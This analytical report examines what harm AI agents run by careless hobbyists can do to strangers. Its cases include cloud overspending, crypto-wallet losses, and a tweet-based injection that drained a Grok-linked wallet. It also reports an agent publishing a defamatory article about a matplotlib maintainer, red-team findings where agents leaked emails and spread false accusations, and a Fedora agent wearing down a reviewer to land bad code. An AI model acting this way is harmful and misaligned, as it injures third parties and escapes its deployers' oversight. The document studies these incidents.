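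Watching what an agent starts is faster than watching what it costs. AWS records a request for a new server within minutes, long before the charge appears in the billing data. InfoQ recommends setting up an alert for such requests before giving an agent its first key. Google's automatic warnings about unusual AI spending also use early estimates, which they compare with each project's own history. They should work particularly well for small customers, because $14,000 stands out at an agency that usually pays $15 a month but might look normal at a bank. But a warning doesn't stop the spending until somebody reads it, and the deployer may be asleep when it arrives.

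This is why Willison wants hard caps to be the default, with a checkbox to turn them off. In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026), he answers the objection that businesses don't want their websites to fail because of a budget by saying that most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. Heaton thinks an experiment should stop when it reaches its limit, but an online shop on its busiest day probably should not. Hobbyists' agents are nearly all experiments in this sense, so a default cap would do their owners little harm. If providers adopted such caps and mainly businesses opted out, small deployers really would have little computing power to misuse.

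The new caps have weaknesses. AWS lets a project's owner remove the limit at any time, so an agent with the owner's full access, like the one that tried to scan DN42, could presumably remove it too. A limit that only the provider controls would prevent this. AWS also permanently deletes a project's data if nobody acts within 90 days of the limit pausing the project, so a hobbyist who has lost interest could lose data they forgot was stored nowhere else.

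### Whether an agent can open its own account

Limits on existing accounts are less useful if an agent can open new ones. AWS says it is introducing a sign-up process that accepts an existing login, such as a Google or GitHub account. An agent working in a browser where its owner is signed in to Google can use that login too. It might still need a card number or a phone number for verification, but its owner can supply these. One of the OpenClaw users on Reddit was already trying to get an agent a phone number and a debit card.

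A new AWS customer can also use computing before paying anything. In July 2025 AWS (2025) began giving new customers $100 of credit when they sign up and up to $100 more for trying its services. On the free plan, the account expires after six months or when the credit runs out, so an agent that opened one could spend at most $200 of Amazon's money. That is a sensible limit on Amazon's losses, but $200 can buy a lot of activity directed at other people.

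Lan Tian reports that about two months before the expensive agent arrived, another agent had correctly submitted its own registration to DN42, although its network never connected to anyone else's. Agents can therefore complete at least some of the steps that a person would. DN42's members then excluded agents altogether, but a cloud provider has less reason to do so, because an agent with a working card brings in income.

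Providers can be strict about identity when their own money is involved. After the 2025 billing error, one developer disputed Google's charges through a bank. According to PPC Land, Google disabled the developer's payment profile and asked for copies of a government ID and the payment card, which the bank had already told the developer to destroy.

### What $100, $1,000 and $10,000 can rent

The table uses the cases above to estimate roughly what an agent can get for a given sum. Its first row is based on the $5-a-month server that could reportedly have scanned DN42. The other rows show how long the money would last at each case's average rate of spending.

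| | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small servers for a month | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| The DN42 agent's setup | 22 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes | 37 hours |
| The thieves' use of the agency's keys | 10 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes | 17 hours |
| The financial company's looping agent | 7 seconds | 72 seconds | 12 minutes |

The times are approximate because spending on these accounts was uneven. The DN42 agent added servers gradually, and the thieves may have spent their $14,000 in much less than a day. A new customer would also probably reach a quota long before starting 2,000 servers.

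Still, $100 is within reach of almost anyone who can afford a computer, and it can rent 20 servers for a month. The price is also a poor guide to how much harm the servers could do to other people. A careful scan of DN42 needed one server at $5 a month and would have bothered hardly anyone. At the rate of the actual bill, $100 would have paid for 22 minutes of the agent's oversized scan, enough time at 20 gigabits a second to send about 3.3 terabytes of traffic to a network made up mostly of small servers.

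## Crypto wallets and the size of possible losses

When an agent overspends on a cloud account, the bank can usually refuse the charge or the provider can reduce the bill, as Amazon did after the DN42 scan. A deployer who gives an agent a crypto wallet loses most of this protection.

### What a signing key can do

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and a cryptocurrency payment is an entry in it. Each address on the ledger has a matching secret number called the signing key. To make a payment, a program writes a message with the recipient and the amount, then signs it with the key. The computers check that the signature is valid and that the address has enough money. They don't check who used the key or whether the payment makes sense, so they also accept payments signed by a thief.

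No bank can reverse a crypto payment, so getting the money back depends on the recipient, public pressure or the police, as CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains. Some tokens have built-in controls that help their issuers recover them, but an owner cannot count on that.

On the other hand, a simple wallet cannot go into debt, so an agent with $20 in its wallet can lose at most $20. A cloud customer can owe thousands of dollars by morning. If the money in the wallet is the deployer's own, the deployer bears the whole loss. Premise 3 therefore holds almost perfectly here, and hobbyists who keep small balances are safer with a wallet than with an AWS account that bills after use.

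The deployer does not fully control the balance, though. Anyone can pay into a wallet without asking its owner. This helps people who want donations, like the DN42 deployer who asked for cryptocurrency, but it also means a wallet can come to hold far more than its owner meant to risk.

### Lobstar Wilde

Nick Pash, an OpenAI employee, had been experimenting with an OpenClaw agent for a few weeks. At first it had no money and could talk only to him. He changed that because, as he wrote under the name pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, "harmless is boring and I got bored." In February 2026 he named the agent Lobstar Wilde and gave it a Twitter account, access to trading services and a wallet with $50,000 in it.

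The agent attracted thousands of followers within hours. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency token named after it, gave its wallet about 5% of the supply and arranged for the wallet to receive trading fees. The agent began regularly buying small amounts of the token and giving them to people who begged for money online.

A few days later the agent stopped working. The name of a tool call had exceeded the AI provider's limit of 200 characters, so the provider rejected every request that included the conversation. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old messages. Reading them restored its habit of giving tokens away, but not its knowledge that it already owned 52 million of them.

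A man then asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of its token, but mistook its whole balance for the purchase and sent him everything. Outside observers suspected a misplaced decimal point, but Pash traced the mistake to the lost memory.

Reports of the loss differ widely. The agent's own post, which ForkLog reproduces, put it at a quarter of a million dollars. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives $441,788, and Pash rounds the figure to $450,000. For 52.4 million tokens, the agent's figure works out to about 0.48 cents each and Whale Alert's to about 0.84 cents. COIN360 reports that the token rose from 0.38 to 1.1 cents as the story spread, so the two figures could easily reflect prices at different moments.

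The recipient sold part of the gift for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert. At 0.84 cents a token, selling 9% of the gift would have raised that much, so the sale doesn't show that the whole gift was worth only $40,000. But he almost certainly could not have sold all of it for $441,788.

### How a new token makes a wallet look rich

The paper value of a holding is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. For a new token, that price may come from a handful of small purchases. Many new tokens trade through a pool, a program that holds some of the token and some money and lets people swap one for the other. In the commonest design, a pool with *x* tokens and *y* dollars keeps *x* × *y* constant. Ignoring fees, someone who sells *d* tokens receives

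*y* × *d* / (*x* + *d*).

Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $80,000, so the price is 0.8 cents per token. At that price, a wallet with 50 million tokens is worth $400,000. Selling them all would bring in $80,000 × 50/60, or about $66,700. Even selling a billion tokens could not bring in more than $80,000, because that is all the money in the pool.

Tokens cost very little to create, so strangers can give a popular agent tokens that appear to be worth a fortune even though nobody has paid that much for them. Headlines about how much an agent has lost are therefore a poor guide to the harm. A better measure is what the owner paid for the tokens or what a buyer would have paid for all of them.

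By that measure, Pash lost little. He had not bought the 52 million tokens, and he writes that publicity and trading fees brought the wallet's value to more than $300,000 by the end of the day. Other people who held the token may have borne some of the harm, because a large sale lowers the price. Pash reports that the token's total value recovered within an hour.

The case mostly supports the argument about reckless users, since the agent could not lose more than its wallet contained. But the wallet's contents were worth, on paper, several times what Pash had decided to risk. He was also not a beginner. He understood how agents lose their memory between sessions, and wrote afterwards that he "still had an oversight that cost real money". His technical review is about memory, but a limit of $500 per payment would have stopped the transfer whatever the agent had forgotten.

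### The wallet tied to Grok

In May 2026 an outsider took tokens from a wallet that hardly anyone was looking after. Bankr, a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by posting on X, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of these accounts belongs to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

An outsider got Grok to post a reply containing a payment instruction. Bankr's agent treated the reply as a genuine order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the outsider's address. Nobody had stolen a key, and each program did something it was designed to do, since Grok answers questions and Bankr acts on posts.

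The reported losses from the Grok wallet are also paper values. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the loss at roughly $150,000, but also gives a value of nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives $200,000.

It is unclear who owned this money, which came from trading fees on DRB, an unofficial token associated with Grok. Bankr's founder says that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, that nobody at xAI administered it, and that Bankr does not hold its keys, although Bankr's software signed the transfer. DRB holders also expected a say in how the money was used. Because no person was clearly in charge of the agent's spending and no one's savings were clearly at risk, no one had much reason to be careful.

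Peaster reports that Bankr once stopped its agent from responding to Grok to protect the fees, and that the wallet then received at least another $600,000. Bankr left this block out when it later rewrote the agent. Before the transfer, the outsider also expanded the wallet's permissions by sending it a membership token that unlocked more of Bankr's features. This is a problem for premise 3, which depends on the deployer deciding what an agent can do.

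Bankr said that 80% of the money was returned, which would leave $30,000 to $35,000 missing on BeInCrypto's figures. On one account, the outsider might keep the rest as a reward for finding the flaw. A group representing DRB holders disputed this, calling the transfer theft and saying that he offered to return the 80% only after members had found out who he was. If so, the recovery depended on identifying him, and a thief who stayed anonymous might have kept everything.

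### Wallets and contracts with other people's money

A wallet's balance limits the possible loss, but that limit is reassuring only if the balance is small or belongs to the deployer. In February 2026, the company DXRG announced that more than 1,500 traders had put over $6.1 million into wallets controlled by AI agents for a 21-day trading contest. In its press release, *DXRG.AI Announces 1,500+ Traders Just Handed $6.1M to AI Agents* (2026), the company boasts that the traders could not make any trades themselves.

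The average deposit was about $4,000. Each trader had chosen to take the risk and could lose only their own deposit, so their individual positions were similar to that of the hobbyist with the $20 wallet. But a fault in the system they shared could have affected all 1,500 traders at once, and their combined losses might have been more than the company could repay.

Smart contracts hold much larger sums. These are programs on a blockchain that pay out money according to their code. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, uses them to provide services such as lending and trading without a bank. Thousands of people may deposit money in the same contract, but an ordinary user's agent can normally withdraw only that user's share. For most hobbyists, the possible loss is therefore still limited to their own balance.

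A crypto wallet's balance is a poor guide to possible losses when its owner runs a smart contract. Such people often hold keys that can change the contract's rules or move its funds, and these keys may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a thief even if the wallet is empty. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that a thief took about $280 million from the DeFi project Drift in April 2026 after gaining control of its administrative powers.

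The Drift theft, which Bloomberg does not attribute to an AI agent, is evidence of how much can depend on administrative access. A developer could expose such access to a coding agent by leaving a key in a project folder. PocketOS made a similar mistake with a token that could delete its database. Railway restored the database, but it could not have reversed a cryptocurrency payment.

### Flash loans

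A flash loan provides a large sum without collateral, but the borrower must repay it, with a fee, within the same blockchain transaction. This is possible because a transaction can contain many steps, such as borrowing, using and repaying the money, and the blockchain carries out either all of them or none. If the borrower cannot repay, the whole transaction fails and the ledger stays as though the loan had never happened.

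The lender therefore has no reason to ask what the borrower owns. Someone with a few dollars for network fees can borrow millions for an instant. Cheap cloud computing also gives people power beyond their wealth, but these loans are an extreme case.

However, flash loans add less risk from ordinary mistakes than their size suggests, because the rule that protects the lender also protects a careless borrower from most of them. Suppose an agent borrows $10 million and loses 1% on a bad trade, leaving it $100,000 short. If its wallet cannot cover the difference, the whole transaction is reversed, including the trade, and the deployer loses only the network fee.

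The danger is a transaction that succeeds and harms other people. If a badly written contract pays out too much when a very large sum passes through it, an agent could borrow that sum, repay the loan and keep the profit at the expense of the contract's other users. The deployer would risk almost nothing, and the possible harm to others would depend on how much money the contract held.

This would usually be deliberate misuse. But an agent with vague instructions to make money might also find such a flaw, and an attacker who had taken over an agent might direct it to use one. The deployer's small balance would not limit the harm in either case. Neither the Lobstar Wilde case nor the Grok wallet case involved a flash loan, so for careless deployers this is still only a possibility.

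### Claims that agents lost more than $40 million

Some accounts of 2026 report far higher losses from AI agents than these cases suggest. *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever* (Noda, 2026) describes attackers who fed false prices to trading agents and took more than $45 million. The post appeared on the blog of a company that sells services to blockchain developers. It doesn't name the project that lost the money or give a source for the theft, which is odd for one of the year's larger crypto losses.

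The DeFi company Step Finance lost $40 million to theft in January. Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the theft was "a result of our executive team's devices being compromised". The security firm Halborn also attributes it to compromised devices and says better protection of private keys might have prevented it. Noda blames AI agents, claiming that excessive permissions let them move more than 261,000 SOL, but neither Step Finance nor Halborn mentions an agent.

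Even the size of the Step Finance theft is uncertain. The security company CertiK counted 261,854 SOL, worth about $28.9 million, and Halborn put the loss at around $30 million. Step Finance itself reported a loss of $40 million, of which it had recovered about $4.7 million.

Noda also lists a $5 million theft from Makina Finance, in which attackers used flash loans. Together with the $40 million from Step Finance, that makes exactly $45 million, so the supposed single exploit may have started as a total for several incidents that someone later reported as one. This is a guess, but there is no good reason to count the $45 million as a separate loss. The Step Finance money does not belong in a total for AI agents on present evidence.

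The two cases in which an agent clearly played a role, Lobstar Wilde and the Grok wallet, total about $650,000 at their highest paper values, less than 2% of $40 million. Some accidents have no doubt gone unreported, since few people want to admit that their agent lost their savings. Still, the large totals are not evidence against the argument about reckless users.

Step Finance does count against premise 2 in a different way. Its executives' computers gave access to tens of millions of dollars, and a personal agent on one of those computers might have had that access too.

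### How much agents actually pay

Most payments by agents seem to be tiny. Many go through x402, a system that lets a website charge a program for a piece of data or a calculation. The program signs a payment in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar, and the website then sends the data or the result.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 280 days of x402 payments on the blockchain Base, ending in June 2026. The researchers counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. But 21% of the payments were fictitious, such as wallets paying themselves, and another 64% stayed within clusters of linked wallets. The researchers could trace only $187,861 from apparently independent payers to services in the system's main catalogue. Independent trade could have totalled as much as $20.3 million,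 because many recipients could not be identified.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found little money in ERC-8004, a public registry where people can register agents and rate them. By 13 May 2026 the registry had 173,473 registrations on three blockchains, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed a service.

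On Base, agents that had received at least one traceable payment had taken in an average of $16.74 and a median of $0.70. Both figures leave out some money, because Xiong and colleagues excluded payments to wallets shared by several agents and could not trace payments made through an intermediary account. The figures also measure what agents earned, which may differ from what their owners let them spend.

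These results support premise 2 for the typical agent, but not for the exceptions. The average in the registry study is 24 times the median, so a few agents received most of the money. More importantly, past payments do not show how much a wallet could lose. An agent that has only spent 32 cents at a time may have $50,000 available. Lobstar Wilde's one mistaken transfer was worth, on paper, about 1.4 million times the average x402 payment.

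The registry is also a weak substitute for a bank's fraud checks. An agent could look up a stranger's ratings before paying, but almost none of the ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent they rated. On Base, the researchers linked 90.6% of reviewers to groups that appeared to be coordinated. A single false review cost about a quarter of a cent and could typically raise an agent's score on Base above 90 out of 100. An agent that trusted these scores could make an irreversible payment to a highly rated fraudster.

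### Spending limits and who sets them

Wallet providers have begun to offer some of the controls that banks offer. In February 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced wallets for agents. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, users can cap an agent's spending per session and the size of each payment. The Paypers adds that the wallet keeps the signing key out of the text the model reads, so an agent cannot simply repeat the key to a stranger. Nobody has to approve each payment, but Coinbase screens transactions automatically.

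Such screening may catch payments to addresses with a known criminal history. It probably would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde's payment, which went to an ordinary man who told a sad story.

A $500 limit on each payment would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's huge transfer, but an agent stuck in a loop could still empty a $50,000 wallet with 100 payments. A session cap of $1,000 would block the payments after the second. How well that works depends on what counts as a session. If an OpenClaw agent started a new one every time its half-hourly timer went off, the same cap would allow $48,000 a day.

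Dollar caps are also awkward for new tokens. At 0.84 cents per token, a $500 limit would let an agent send about 59,000 of Lobstar Wilde's tokens, but that number would change with every jump in the price. A wallet that had no price for a token might be unable to apply the limit. A list of approved recipients avoids this problem, but it would also have prevented the agent from giving money to strangers, which was most of what it did.

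Deployers can largely decline these controls. Eco, a company in the same business, says the user chooses Coinbase's caps when creating the wallet. A permissive deployer can presumably set them as high as the balance. Cloudflare, which helps run and protect websites, has announced wallets in which the account's owner sets each agent's spending limit. This division is sensible as long as the agent cannot log in as the owner. Bankr's controls, including approved recipients and a switch to ignore instructions in X replies, are also optional.

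A hobbyist can also skip these services and store a signing key in a file on the laptop where OpenClaw runs. An agent that can read the file and run any command can sign its own payments, so a spending limit in the wallet's software would not stop it. The surest protection in that case is a low balance, which the owner has to maintain by moving out any funds that strangers send.

A small company whose agents trade with its customers' deposits has less reason to set a cap than someone with $50,000 of their own in a wallet. Customers could insist on a cap before depositing, but they would need to know who can raise it. The company's own agent may be able to if it has the administrator's key.

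## Harm to strangers that needs no valuable access

An agent with no money and no cloud account can still bother strangers and take up their time. Almost anyone can open a free account on a social network, an email service or GitHub, and an agent with one can publish articles, send messages and submit code. Nobody would pay much for such an account, so under premise 2 its owner has little valuable access.

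Premise 3 is still literally true, because the agent can do only what its accounts allow. But an account's value is a poor measure of the harm an agent can do with it. For example, an agent could make someone lose their job by publishing a false accusation on a new blog that would be worth little to a thief.

The deployer's wealth hardly affects this kind of harm either, because a student's agent can publish the same article as a bank's. The possible harm, *H*, is therefore about the same for everyone, and its covariance with *p* is close to zero. The argument that reckless users can do little damage then loses its main support. If premise 1 is right, hobbyists will cause most of this kind of harm.

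Much of this harm will be trivial. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) mentions an Australian gym-goer who lost a place on a waitlist because of somebody else's AI assistant. The assistant presumably needed only an ordinary gym membership.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Outsiders can propose changes to its code by opening a pull request on GitHub. A maintainer, usually a volunteer, reads the request and accepts or closes it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and three later posts, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, describes what happened when he closed a pull request.

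In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to make matplotlib slightly faster. It was responding to a task that, as Willison notes, was labelled "Good first issue". The project keeps such tasks for beginners, who learn from them and may stay to help. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, and had spent longer describing and measuring it than writing the code would have taken. The project also requires a person who understands the change to be involved in any new code. Shambaugh closed the request.

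The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own website. The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice and claimed he had rejected the code because he was afraid AI would make him worthless. The agent had searched for his past contributions and personal information, and mixed what it found with invented details. A second article listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". The agent later posted an apology, then kept submitting code to other projects.

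The maintainers eventually decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the type of computer, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub using a method that a reader had sent him. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours in, and the agent continued for another 51 hours without anyone stopping it.

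Shambaugh could not find out who was responsible. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, required only an unverified X account to join. Anyone can run OpenClaw on their own computer, so no company could switch the agent off. Shambaugh publicly asked people with OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs.

The deployer came forward anonymously six days after the article. In the statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, the deployer calls the project "a social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The deployer had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, and to set its own reminders for almost everything. Most of the deployer's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported comments on its work, the deployer usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent passed on complaints about the article, the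 deployer told it to "act more professional".

The deployer did not explain why the agent kept running for those six days. Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down, and the account then went quiet.

### How far the deployer directed the attack

The deployer denies ordering the article or reading it before the agent published it. The denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but "did" is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since the statements before and after it are denials.

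Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction. The agent produced two researched articles of about a thousand words, with obvious errors, faster than a person could have written them by hand. Their style also differs from that of the deployer's statement, which has spelling mistakes and a less focused argument. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone were using it to provoke people.

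He gives a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved the attack. Nobody can verify an anonymous statement, and outsiders have no record of the messages between the deployer and the agent. The deployer could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours. Activity that long is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but it doesn't show who chose the target.

The remaining 5% covers the possibility that a person was pretending to be an agent. This was plausible in early 2026. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

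Even if the deployer is telling the truth, it is unclear how much of the agent's behaviour came from their instructions. OpenClaw keeps a description of an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which both the owner and the agent can edit. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, and others read like AI writing. The deployer did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so they may not have known what instructions the agent was following.

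The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. It included a crudely worded instruction not to be unpleasant, but nothing in the program enforced it, just as nothing had enforced Summer Yue's instruction to confirm before deleting email.

If the deployer ordered the attack, it was deliberate harassment, and we can learn little from it about carelessness. But the agent would have needed the same free accounts either way.

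### Isolation that protects only the deployer

The deployer of the agent MJ Rathbun followed much of the usual security advice. The agent ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the deployer's system, and had its own accounts, so it could not leak the deployer's personal data. If it had deleted everything it could reach, the deployer would have lost little more than an experiment. The deployer also switched between AI models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

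The deployer's precautions did not protect Shambaugh. The virtual machine kept the agent away from the deployer's files, but it had an internet connection, because an agent that submits code to other people's projects needs one. The separate accounts made things worse for Shambaugh because they did not carry the deployer's name, which protected the deployer's reputation and left him with nobody to complain to. According to the theory of untraceable injurers, a deployer who can't be identified has little reason to take care, even if they could easily pay for the harm.

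Requiring approval for the agent's commands could have protected him, since the deployer could have read the article in about five minutes. But the deployer didn't want messages from the agent and had asked it to blog frequently instead. The deployer checked on the agent by reading the blog, and so could read posts only once they were public.

The deployer's choices fit Shavell's model well. The deployer isolated the agent, which reduces the deployer's own losses, but skipped reviewing articles before publication, a step that mainly reduces harm to others. The number of hobbyists who isolate their agents is therefore weak evidence of how safe those agents are for other people.

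Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. He was unusually well prepared, since he already followed OpenClaw and recognised the author as an agent rather than an obsessive person who might hurt him. He had also removed his personal information from the companies that sell it. Someone who had never heard of AI agents might have been frightened, or might not have found the article until an employer asked about it.

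### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents and invited twenty AI researchers to make them fail. The researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, and many tried to trick them into misbehaving. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own storage, an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own instructions.

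The paper describes eleven main cases. In one, two agents helped each other download research papers and did no harm. In another, the company providing the Kimi model repeatedly cut off answers about politically sensitive subjects, which was a nuisance to the user. The table sorts the other nine by who was harmed most.

| What the agent did | Who bore most of the harm | What it used |
|---|---|---|
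| Wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret | Owner | Control of its machine |
| Exchanged messages with another agent for at least nine days | Owners | A chat account |
| Let a stranger's large attachments overwhelm the mail server | Owner | An email account |
| Deleted its memory files for someone posing as its owner | Owner | Control of its machine |
| Gave a stranger details of 124 emails and the text of nine | People who had written to it | A mailbox |
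| Revealed a bank account number and a correspondent's secret | Owner and correspondent | A mailbox |
| Named six researchers in public without their consent | The researchers | Accounts it could post from |
| Removed people from a chat server under rules a stranger had planted | Those people | Administrator rights |
| Emailed a false accusation to all its contacts | The person it accused | An email account |

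The owners bore most of the harm in four cases, and other people bore at least some of it in five. Some of the owners' losses were tiny. For example, the nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), roughly the length of a short novel.

Only the case of the six researchers and the last case clearly count against premise 3. The email leaks required entrusted access to a mailbox containing other people's messages, and the removals required control of the chat server. An agent could name the researchers or spread the accusation using only accounts that anyone can open.

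In the accusation case, which took place after the two weeks, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash. She told Ash that a named man was planning violence and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several wrote to ask about the message. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account there was suspended for an unrelated reason. Isolating Ash's machine did not stop the email.

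These results cannot show how often such harm happens. Shapira and colleagues write that they did not set out to estimate failure rates, because a single success proves that a weakness exists. They did not record every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate how often attempts succeeded. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Fewer skilled, determined people probably try to trick an ordinary hobbyist's agent, although it may run for much longer than the study's two weeks.

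The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an email, however the researcher presented the request. Another decoded a hidden message, recognised it as an attempt to spread malicious instructions and refused to pass it on. The same agent also rejected more than 14 variations on a trick that used fake administrator commands.

The agents in the study rarely pursued goals on their own initiative, which is relevant to the dispute about matplotlib. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Faulty timers explain some of this, but the researchers saw no change after fixing them. MJ Rathbun worked for days because its deployer had told it to set reminders and stop asking questions. So the deployer was largely responsible for the agent's persistence, even if the deployer never mentioned Shambaugh.

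### Fedora and other volunteer projects

Volunteers and employees of the software company Red Hat develop Fedora, a free operating system. In May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on its quality testing, looked through one contributor's activity and found what he took to be an unsupervised agent. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the agent had assigned bug reports to the contributor, who was not responsible for the software concerned, and had closed other reports too early or with plausible but wrong explanations.

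It also submitted an incorrect fix to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying until the maintainer gave in and accepted the code. The Anaconda team later reversed the change, but two related changes had already been released. According to LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, the agent had also submitted code to several other projects, and some had accepted it.

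Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* quotes Williamson calling the results "erratic". LinuxSecurity's *Fedora AI Contributor Incident Highlights New Open Source Risks* reports no evidence that the agent installed malware or a hidden way into anyone's computer. The main harm was the time maintainers spent cleaning up.

The contributor says that someone stole his credentials and that he had nothing to do with the agent. If so, whoever ran it broke into an account first, which makes this partly a case of deliberate misuse. It is also a weaker test of premise 3 than the matplotlib case, because the account had privileges in the project, which Fedora has since revoked. But the most serious step, getting bad code accepted by outlasting a tired reviewer, needed no special privileges, and a newcomer with a free account could presumably have tried it too.

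Other projects must also handle many AI-written contributions. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from authors at the Association for Computing Machinery that AI coding tools create more review work for projects that often lack reliable funding. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI software, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026). If a maintainer needed 15 minutes for each pull request, the backlog would take about 200 hours.

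Unsupervised agents probably produced only some of this work. People also paste in code from a chatbot, which Shambaugh says was the main problem at matplotlib until early 2026. Either way, making a contribution can now take far less effort than reviewing it.

Vercel used its own agents to work through the backlog. Some other projects, including the drawing tool tldraw, have stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. GitHub now lets maintainers restrict who can open pull requests and issues.

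These limits work somewhat like the quotas on cloud accounts, in that the service restricts agents when their deployers won't. DN42's volunteers did the same when they banned agents from their network. But restrictions on outsiders also exclude people. A student who wants to fix their first bug may find the project closed because of other people's agents.

### Whether small harms stay small

These harms are real but small. Shambaugh kept his reputation and his role at matplotlib, and called the attack "ineffectual" in his first post. Fedora reversed the bad code. Nobody in these cases lost anything comparable to PocketOS's database, even temporarily. A typical hobbyist's agent probably won't do serious damage to a stranger.

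The total harm could still be large. Suppose 10,000 deployers each run an agent that wastes two hours of other people's time a month. No single deployer has done anything very serious, but strangers lose 20,000 hours a month, the working time of about 125 full-time employees. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have good real ones. In November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, the communication researcher Matias (2026) was still asking online whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment.

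One person can also do much more harm by running many agents. Shambaugh warned that someone with a hundred agents could defame thousands of people. A hundred small servers would cost about $500 a month, plus the cost of the AI models. This is a prediction, and none of the cases here involves a hobbyist with that many agents.

Large groups of agents have caused trouble for strangers, but a laboratory was running them. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's AI Agents Went Rogue and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes more than a thousand agents coordinating through a message board they had improvised during OpenAI's test in July. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that they also impersonated one of its administrators, using an account name with a Cyrillic letter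 in place of a nearly identical Latin one. The agents probably needed no valuable access to post their messages, since wikis commonly let visitors edit pages.

The harm can also grow if many other people depend on the target. An agent that pressures a maintainer into accepting bad code can affect everyone who installs the next version. This happened on a small scale when the Fedora agent got a wrong fix accepted and related changes reached a release. MJ Rathbun pressured a maintainer of even more widely used software but got nothing accepted. There is no evidence that either case seriously harmed the software's users.

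Restrictions on newcomers would not remove this danger. Chiang points out that in two major attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious versions came from already trusted developer accounts. The Fedora agent also worked through an established contributor's account.

A false story can spread when other people or programs copy it. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with MJ Rathbun, usually where someone had linked directly to its article. Agents can also distort stories about one another. After Ash posted about wiping its email, another agent put Ash on a public list of "arrests" and accused it of stealing a password.

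The news site Ars Technica then covered the attack and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It later admitted that AI had invented them. He suspects that a chatbot made them up because it could not read his website, which blocks AI programs. The quotations added new errors to the story rather than repeating the agent's accusations.

Ars Technica withdrew the story, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as reputation working properly, because the site could lose readers, who made that clear in more than 1,300 comments. MJ Rathbun's article stayed online even after the agent apologised for it.
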